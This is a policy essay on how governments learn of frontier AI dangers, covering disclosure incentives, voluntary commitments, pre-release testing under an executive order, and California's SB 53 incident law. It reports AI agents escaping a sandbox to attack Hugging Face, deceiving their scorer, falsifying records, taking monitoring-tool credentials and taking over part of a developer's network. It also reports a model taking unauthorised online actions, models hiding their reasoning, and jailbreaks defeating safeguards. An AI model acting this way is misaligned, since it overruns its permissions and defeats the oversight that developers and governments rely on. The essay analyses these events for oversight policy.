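In practice, a developer has many test results and can publish only some of them, so it is also unrealistic to assume that it has either one decisive piece of evidence or none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews models in which the sender can reveal any subset of its evidence, and finds that unravelling fails there too if nobody else knows how much evidence exists. Officials then face the completeness problem again, because if they receive 40 results, whether alarming or reassuring, they can't tell whether there were 50.

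The example also assumes that officials know the odds and reason correctly from silence. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders held private information that they could reveal to receivers. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A government facing a new kind of AI danger would have had little such feedback. But officials who cared more about the worst case than about the average would treat silence more harshly than the formula implies, and more developers would then speak.

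### Would compulsory disclosure discourage testing?

A government could order developers to disclose what they find, but a developer can avoid disclosing a bad result by not running the test. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) analyses firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products will cause. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. A mandatory rule removes that option, which makes a test less valuable to the firm, so fewer firms will pay for one.

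In the worked example, where q = 0.5, a developer that doesn't test gets the government's default estimate of t = 0.41. If it tests and can withhold the result, it gets the true figure when that is above 0.41 and 0.41 otherwise, which raises its expected rating by (1 − t)²/2, or about 0.17. Under a disclosure rule that everyone obeys, officials know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they give its model the overall average of 0.5. Testing and publishing also yields 0.5 on average, so a developer that cares only about its rating gains nothing from testing. The rule therefore removes one reason to test, though real developers have others, such as finding faults before their customers do.

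Economists disagree about how much this matters. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that compulsory disclosure is desirable for sellers. Polinsky and Shavell found that either voluntary or compulsory disclosure can be better. They favor voluntary disclosure when it leads firms to test more and so reveal more good news. A government looking for emergencies mainly needs the bad news, so that benefit is small. Voluntary disclosure would help it mostly if a developer that privately discovered a danger then dealt with it, as OpenAI did by restricting Astra.

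A developer may also have a good idea of the result before it runs the test, for example from its pretraining loss. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that compulsory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners already know more than buyers before investigating, and that voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. A developer that expects an alarming result has the most to gain by not running the test. Officials could treat a missing test as a bad sign only if they knew it was missing.

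Polinsky and Shavell say compulsory disclosure would be desirable if a government could also perfectly regulate how firms gather information, including which tests they run, but they point out that regulators know too little to do this. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier rider, and don't require tests of the cables' durability. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

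The gap is probably wider for AI, where a model may have abilities that nobody thought to test. The effort put into testing also matters, since a rule that named only ExploitBench would not have required the harder test that OpenAI built for Astra. Compulsory testing is still worth having, because officials can then be certain that some evidence exists, and a developer that stays silent about those results cannot claim ignorance.

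Liability can also change the incentives. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless. Customers then don't need to know the risk, because they will receive compensation, and firms include the risk in their prices. This result doesn't carry over well to an AI catastrophe, because the victims may not be customers and the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

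### Reasons to keep quiet and reasons to speak

Real developers care about much more than a safety rating. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four obstacles to reporting. A report may reveal trade secrets, damage the developer's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. It may also put the developer at a disadvantage if competitors don't report their own problems.

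Competition sometimes gives a developer reason to disclose what it knows. Smith's lecture explains that a company gains by announcing good news that discourages its rivals, but loses if the news would also help them. A developer might therefore publish a benchmark score that shows it is ahead, yet hide the training method that produced it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding the redacted parts of METR's report from a parliamentary committee. The evidence most useful to competitors may also be what a government needs to judge how fast AI is improving.

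Developers also have reason to fear what a government will do with a warning. Anthropic's public warnings about Mythos made it easier for officials to justify the order against Fable in June. A rival could conclude from the dispute that candour is risky, but it could also conclude that officials will react worse if they hear of a problem from somebody else, as they did from Amazon.

Developers also have good reasons to speak. Smith suggests that managers disclose bad news more often than the simple models predict because doing so may earn the company a reputation for openness and avoid lawsuits over delay. An early warning also lets others prepare. Anthropic's briefings in April gave officials some chance to protect banks and power plants before similar models spread. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, adds that advance notice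 of a large training run could help national cyber agencies protect it from spies and saboteurs. Such notice could also make governments less likely to overreact when the model appears.

A developer is more likely to speak if the news will probably come out anyway. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) suggests that after investors learn bad news from another source, managers may release information they had withheld if it shows that things are not as bad as feared. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company. Here's why it matters* (Chan, 2026) argues that OpenAI would have had less incentive to disclose its models' part in the July attack if Hugging Face had not already announced a breach. A developer would face no such pressure over an accident that stayed inside its own network, except perhaps from a whistleblower.

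Kolt and colleagues suggest ways to encourage developers to report. The law could shield developers from liability arising from their reports and penalise false ones. Reports to competitors could leave out the developer's name, while trusted government bodies would still receive it. In a voluntary scheme, developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they reported in good faith. These measures would make reporting less risky for a developer, but it would still have to expect that an alarming report might stop its work.

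### How well have developers kept their promises?

Developers have made several public promises to disclose safety information. The first major set came in 2023, when 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

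A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had done anything. Some companies may keep their security measures secret for good reasons, but outsiders can't distinguish them from companies that broke their promise, and the White House created no way to check. The scores are somewhat more encouraging for the companies most likely to discover an emergency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent.

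Some developers were also slow to give government testers the access they had promised. Four leading developers agreed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given AISI this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

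The most ambitious promises came at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the deadline as the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Nine months after that deadline, Zhang and colleagues reported that eight of the 20 companies had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

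The 12 frameworks that did appear are hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to check later whether it had done it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found it often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, although Anthropic and the technology company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews.

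The Seoul text also gives companies considerable freedom to stay silent. They promised to be open with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They promised to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate". Under the text, the company decides what is appropriate, so a developer could withhold an alarming result from its government and plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

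Some safety reports came late or not at all. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. Google's defenders could argue that it had promised the White House a report, but not on the day of release. In the meantime, outsiders didn't know whether Google had tested Gemini at all or had found something worrying. In Dye's model, this uncertainty makes it safe for a developer to stay silent.

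This record mostly concerns routine paperwork, so it is weak evidence of what a developer would do in an emergency. A company that publishes a report late might still call the government immediately about a real danger. Anthropic and OpenAI were more open about Mythos and Astra than any of these promises required. But the record does show that companies tend to keep voluntary promises only partly when nobody sets precise terms or checks compliance.

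OpenAI itself argues that voluntary promises are not enough. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its June blueprint for a federal framework, states that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. It would also have independent assessors examine powerful internal models, and have developers share measurements of how much AI is speeding up their research. If Congress enacted this, officials would have to infer less from what developers don't disclose.

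But the blueprint would let developers decide whether to release their models. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if CAISI missed a legal deadline for its evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty. The federal rules would also override state laws on the same risks. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that suits it. Two months later, OpenAI decided by itself when to pause work on Astra and when to resume, though no democratic process existed that could have made those decisions.

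### Could a developer overstate the danger?

Grossman and Dye both assume that everybody knows what the seller wants buyers to believe. Officials can't be so sure what an AI developer wants them to believe. Evidence that a model is dangerously good at hacking may alarm a regulator, but it may also impress investors and customers who want to use the model to defend their networks. A warning could also persuade a government to adopt rules that burden the developer's competitors more than the developer.

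*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a paper in economic theory, shows that a company may systematically disclose unfavourable news when outsiders are unsure how much it would lose or gain by disclosing. An alarming announcement therefore doesn't prove that a developer is being selfless. A developer could also exaggerate the danger without lying, by publishing the tests in which its model broke into a computer and leaving out those in which the model failed.

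A developer's silence is also harder to interpret when officials don't know whether it wants to look safe or dangerous, because they can't assume that it is hiding the worst. The developer may be unsure how officials will react, since the same result may please one audience and frighten another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that keeping quiet can be the safest choice for a company unsure what its audience wants.

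A government that relies on developers may therefore miss an emergency that a company hides, or restrict a harmless model because a company exaggerated the danger. The harm from a missed emergency could be permanent, whereas a government can lift a needless restriction. It therefore makes sense to take warnings seriously even when the company might profit from them. Repeated false alarms would still do lasting damage if they taught officials to ignore true ones. AISI's tests helped to answer suspicions that Anthropic was exaggerating about Mythos, but AISI could run them only because it had access to the model.

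Belfield suggests an easier check that works against both errors. Before a large training run, a developer could report how long the run will take, how much computing power and data it will use, and how capable it expects the model to be. These figures should roughly fit together, because researchers know from experience how performance improves as computing power and data increase. If they don't fit, officials have a reason to ask questions. A developer would have to falsify all of them consistently to escape notice. But even from accurate figures, officials would learn nothing about an ability that neither the company nor the government had thought to predict.

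## Can government testing before release close the gap?

The United States briefly required something like the advance notice that Belfield suggests. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The order made companies tell the government when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to describe how they protected the weights and hand over the results of safety tests.

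The duty began with training, so it applied even to a model that the developer never meant to release. A company can also calculate a training run's computing power in advance, so it didn't need a request from officials to know that it had to report. This avoided the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, in which officials need information before they can establish their right to demand it. But officials had to rely on the company's own account. Until the government wrote guidance on testing, the order also required only the results of tests that companies had chosen to run, so a developer that hadn't tested for a danger had no results to report on it.

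President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The duty had lasted less than 15 months. Since then, federal officials who want to examine a model before its release have depended mainly on the developer's consent.

### Testing by agreement

Developers give that consent through agreements with CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to pre-release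 reviews as well.

The early evaluations did produce public evidence. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 for skill at biology, hacking and software development, and published the results. These included a finding that was unflattering to Anthropic. When the American team tried publicly known jailbreaks on Claude, they got past its safeguards in most cases.

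CAISI no longer publishes such reports. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then CAISI had tested Mythos Preview, and in June it had judged Anthropic's repairs to Fable. The public knows CAISI's conclusions about those repairs mostly through Anthropic and unnamed officials.

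### How Executive Order 14409 works

On 2 June 2026, ten days before his administration forced Fable and Mythos 5 offline, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up the process below.

| Stage | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Agencies build a classified set of tests of hacking ability. | The Treasury, NSA and CISA, with advice from others |
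| Approach | A developer asks whether a model under development is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". | The developer |
| Designation | Officials compare the model with a threshold. | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials |
| Access | The government examines the model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to share it with other trusted partners. | The developer, which offers access and plans the release |
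| Trusted partners | The two sides choose organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. | Both |
| Release | The developer releases the model. The order authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance. | The developer |

The process has to start with the developer, because officials can't designate a model that nobody has brought to them. The order lets a developer come forward while a model is still in development, which could give officials an early view. But the 30 days of access are counted back from a planned release to partners, so if a company plans no release, there is no date to count from.

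Mythos Preview shows how this might work. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, and the company announced the model and its partner programme on 7 April. If the framework had existed, a full 30-day window would have opened on about 8 March. That would have been a real improvement on a briefing around the day of the announcement, but officials would still have got access 12 days after Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic could have shortened the window by offering access later.

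Bargaining helped set the length of the window. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). There is no sign that the final figure came from an estimate of how long a thorough test takes, though it may be a sensible compromise between security and speed. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify risks, that agencies may draw the criteria too narrowly and that major developers may decline to take part.

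A developer might hesitate to decline, given what happened to Anthropic in June. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much review machinery it creates. Officials have been influencing who gets new models. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a government index of 30 records, 28 of which are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The earliest message is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the finished framework.

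### What can a test establish?

A successful attack during a test proves that a model can carry out that attack under those conditions, but a failed attack proves much less, because the testers may have lacked the time, the tools or the right idea. A test that finds nothing should therefore reassure officials only in proportion to how likely it was to find the danger if it existed.

Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and that their tests never raise a false alarm. The chance that the ability is there despite a clean result is:

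chance after a clean test = (0.2 × m) / (0.2 × m + 0.8)

Here m is the probability that the testers miss an ability that the model has. If they miss it 30 per cent of the time, a clean test lowers the chance of danger from 20 per cent to 7 per cent. If they miss it 80 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 17 per cent. These figures are invented. A real agency doesn't know m, because it learns of its misses only when somebody else finds what it overlooked.

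The developer strongly influences m. It supplies the model, and a version that refuses dangerous requests will look weaker than the "helpful-only" version that the company's own staff can test. Testers also need enough computing power to let the model work for a long time, and must know which tools improve its performance. After the test, engineers may retrain the model or connect it to something new. Anthropic promised after the June dispute to give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, which deals with part of this problem. The government would still need a way to confirm that it had received the company's most capable version.

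Testers also mainly find what they look for. Fable's testers looked for a universal jailbreak before its release and found none, but a much narrower technique that Amazon reported days later was enough to get Fable withdrawn.

Executive Order 14409 is even more limited in the risks it addresses. Its benchmark covers only hacking, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the finished framework the same way. A model could be dangerously good at helping people make biological weapons and never qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI can examine such risks under its separate agreements, but the 30-day process and the NSA's threshold do not apply to those examinations.

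Some emergencies would not show up in any test of a finished model. Stolen weights behave exactly like the originals, so a test can't reveal a theft. The effect of AI on AI research depends on how a company uses its models, how much computing power it has and what its staff would have achieved without the models. Even METR, with weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and employees, could estimate the overall acceleration only within a wide range. An agency that received only the model could not have made even that estimate. Testers also can't assume that a model will show them everything it can do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning reveals.

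Pre-deployment testing is therefore best at finding dangerous skills that someone has anticipated, in models that a developer intends to release. Hacking is one such skill, and it was at issue in all three of the year's main confrontations.

### What the government gains

The case for testing is strong despite these limits. Officials who have used a model no longer have to take the developer's word about it. AISI's assessment of Mythos gave Britain an independent reason to believe Anthropic's warning, and in a later test AISI caught Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions on the internet.

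A government can also compare different companies' models. People close to the administration disagreed this year about whether any other company's model matched Mythos. Each developer knows its own unreleased models but can test only its rivals' public ones. An agency that ran the same tests on every company's new model before release could settle such disagreements, and could notice when one company was approaching a danger that another had already reported.

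If the government runs a test itself, the developer also cannot hide a bad result by appearing to have no information, as it can in Dye's model. This benefit covers only the tests the government runs, but those will tend to be the ones it cares about most.

Testing also builds expertise within government, which is a less visible benefit. Officials who never work with frontier models will struggle to interpret even a completely honest report, but after months of attacking the models they will know which questions to ask. In June, according to a US official, testers with this experience at CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first repairs to Fable.

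CAISI's small budget and unstable leadership put that expertise at risk. ABC News reports that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what Britain spends on AISI. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has since also served as its acting director. By October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, adopting the president's preferred term for AI.

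The White House has also drawn the centre closer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics fear that political appointees will alter its findings or tone them down to please the industry. Either could happen, and outsiders would struggle to tell which because the centre has stopped publishing.

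### Britain loses its place in the queue

AISI has more money than CAISI and a longer record of publishing its findings, but it has no legal right to the American models it tests. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the White House did this "because they're American companies" and because Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before allies received the models.

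Anthropic appears to have complied. It made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to a set of American organisations and did not give it to AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

The American position has some merit, since a government will want to repair any flaws a model can find in its networks before more people get the model. But AISI was an experienced tester in an allied state, and its staff were among the people most likely to notice a danger the Americans had missed. A delay also leaves British networks exposed for longer if a model leaks or a rival builds an equivalent.

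Washington reversed its request within weeks. Developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times that cited the Telegraph. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access. Stan reports that Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

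The episode complicates the argument that developers decide first. Anthropic had the model and Britain wanted to test it, yet the decisive request came from the American government. For most countries, then, either the developer of a frontier model or the government of the country where the developer is based can block access to evidence about it. Britain regained access by lobbying. A country with less influence in Washington, or without an institute worth consulting, could not count on doing the same.

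### Would compulsory approval help?

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, replacing voluntary access. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. It would leave stronger state laws in place.

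Requiring approval before release would change a developer's incentives. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can decline to offer access without breaking any rule. With an approval requirement, a regulator could treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse, and the developer would lose time in the market until it supplied what the regulator wanted. Officials would then act more like Grossman's apple buyers, who assume the worst about a box with no label.

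Government testing before release would not ensure that companies report all their own test results. A regulator can see that a company has left a required answer blank, but not that it has left out the results of extra tests. Drug regulators partly solve this problem by having companies submit their trial protocols before testing begins, as Kwon and Casper note, so a regulator can later ask about any planned trial whose results are missing. An AI regulator could likewise ask for a testing plan, but the plan would miss experiments that engineers ran informally, and these may be where a surprising ability first appears.

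A requirement that applies only at release also leaves out internal deployment, and could even encourage more of it. A developer that expected a refusal or a long wait might keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one that was easier to approve. Combining an approval rule with the 2023 order's reports on training runs would help, because officials would at least know that the stronger model existed.

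Approval also puts heavy demands on the tester. An agency with a small budget and no permanent leader may approve whatever it receives, or hold up harmless products because it can't finish testing them. Unnecessary delays would hurt developers and customers, and defenders might have to wait for tools that could help them repair their systems. Delays are easier to justify for the few models near a dangerous threshold than for every update, so the law's definition of an advanced model would matter a great deal.

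The events of June weaken the argument that a voluntary scheme avoids these drawbacks and adapts faster than a statute, because the administration disclaimed any licensing power and then removed two models under an ill-fitting export rule. A statute could at least give the developer published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. But the White House has shown little interest in one. Its new AI task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to pass a bill without the president's signature.

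### A second monopoly on knowledge?

The administration says it finished the framework under Executive Order 14409 by the 1 August deadline, but it has not published it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the companies being examined knew more about the rules than the public did.

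More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to release its AI framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy had requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September the group sued four federal bodies to enforce the request. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the non-profit's description of a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

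Protect Democracy agrees that the government should test frontier models rigorously. But it objects that the executive now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get early access, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group points to the administration's record of retaliating against AI companies as a reason not to trust it.

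The two sides struck an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, seven of which are the framework. According to Bot Mutiny, the government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security, that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protected some of the material, and that the lists of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. It also claimed the privileges that cover legal advice and internal deliberation.

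Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A developer that knew the questions in a hacking benchmark could train its model to score below the threshold. Attackers could use the same questions to learn which weaknesses the NSA takes most seriously. A list of trusted partners would show thieves where to look for a powerful model. The Congressional Research Service adds that sensitive details about models will make the government's own systems a more attractive target, which is a reason to guard those details closely.

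These reasons are much weaker for the procedure. A company or a citizen could know who makes a decision, under what legal authority and how to challenge it without learning any test questions. The government still said it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. It also withheld a framework under the exemption for classified national security information, although Constantin had reported in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the report may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims by early November.

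Secret testing gives the executive evidence of its own, while the developer keeps everything it knew before. Each can sometimes catch the other in a mistake, as Anthropic tried to do when it ran Amazon's problems on weaker models. This is progress on the narrow question of whether a government can learn of a danger before release. Legislators, courts and other countries gain much less, because if the company and the administration agree to say nothing, nobody else will know that there was a finding.

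The objection has more force when the executive wants to act. Schmitt's sovereign decides both whether an emergency exists and what to do about it, and the Roman constitution tried to keep those decisions apart. Under the order, the NSA's director sets the threshold for a dangerous hacking model and decides which models meet it. The same administration has shown that it can force a model offline. An official could cite a classified score against a disliked company or ignore one to protect a favoured company, and outsiders could not tell either case from an honest judgement.

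*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes breaking up this authority without publishing the tests. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would serve as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and work with the agencies concerned, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The NSA and its partners would still make the final decision. The proposal also calls for public criteria for trusted partners, and acknowledges that another assessor would add time and expense.

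The laboratories would be more independent of the companies than of the government, since the Defense Department sponsors several of them. The arrangement would be stronger if their findings also went to people who don't answer to the president, such as the congressional intelligence committees, which already handle classified material. Under that arrangement, a laboratory could have examined Amazon's jailbreak in June and told Congress in confidence whether the order against Fable had a sound basis, without making the technique public.

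## Can a duty to report incidents close the gap?

Government testing before release misses accidents that happen while a company is training a model or running its own tests on it. A duty to report incidents could cover these. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws imposing one on frontier developers, and California's took effect first, on 1 January 2026. Just over six months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and state officials concluded that the company had no duty to tell them.

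### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is considered "large" and has extra duties if its corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

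Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very brief. The form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

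Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. An earlier draft would have made companies publish these reports. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told a committee that companies would instead send them to Cal OES in confidence, according to a CalMatters transcript of the hearing.

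These summaries could tell officials about internal deployment, but the developer decides how thorough its risk assessments are. SB 53 requires it to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses internal risks, but sets no minimum standard for the assessment. The summaries might also never leave Cal OES. The law allows the office to send incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries, and another clause restricts them to staff with a specific need to know. A summary containing signs of runaway AI research might therefore reach only a state emergency office, which has no authority over national security.

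A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but are not subject to the penalty. For any company that is, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law

Much of SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

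A critical safety incident must fit one of four categories.

| Category | What must have happened | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Someone gets at, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury | No reported theft of weights, and nobody hurt |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack, but with damage nowhere near $1 billion |
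| Loss of control | A model escapes control and causes death or bodily injury | Control arguably lost, but nobody hurt |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Only the deception category could have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* omitted that category and reported that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which was designed to measure hacking. KQED nevertheless reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

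Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, analyzed the deception category for the Institute for Law & AI soon after the attack. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but could also be described as simply using every available means to solve their task. They expected the last condition to be the hardest to meet. The attack did limited damage, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds something to the risk of catastrophe, so it is unclear how much added risk an incident must demonstrate. They concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

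On 26 August, evidence came out that agents had deceived their scorer, falsified some records and obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. This strengthens the case for reporting. OpenAI could still reply that a test's scorer is not one of the "controls or monitoring" that the law protects. But 700 agents joining an unsupervised attack on another company looks like fairly good evidence of the risk that the definition describes.

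Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, had already told a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August that the incident did not meet the threshold, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He didn't go through the categories. OpenAI's witness at the hearing said he could not yet give a categorical legal classification because the company was still investigating. OpenAI learned of its models' role on 20 July, so if the attack was reportable, the 15-day deadline had passed on 4 August.

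Cal OES later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reading of the law's text. According to the same article, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the attack, and the investigation may produce a fuller legal analysis.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the deception category is that it is circular. Officials want reports to judge whether an incident reveals a greater risk, but the duty to report begins only once somebody has established that it does. Kwon and Casper found the same problem in the rules on internal deployment.

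Requiring injury leaves an even larger gap in the category for model weights. If a foreign state copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt as a result. By then the thief might have been running the model without its safeguards for months. The legislature evidently knew it could use a wider definition, because SB 53's whistleblower protections also cover thefts that lead to property damage.

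### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI fought Wiener's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The request was mainly to extend SB 53 to serious incidents involving models still in training or under evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for such incidents. The duty to monitor may be more valuable, because a law that required only reporting would have allowed OpenAI to run its July tests without the monitors that would probably have caught the attack.

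OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not a theft of weights or agents taking over part of OpenAI's own network, as they had by 5 July. California's legislative session was in its last days, and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

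The request also came after OpenAI had disclosed the attack and its reputation had suffered, so a duty to disclose similar attacks would burden it mostly in future and would bind its competitors too. That doesn't make the proposal bad. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised OpenAI's conduct over SB 53, welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers.

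### New York, Europe and Congress

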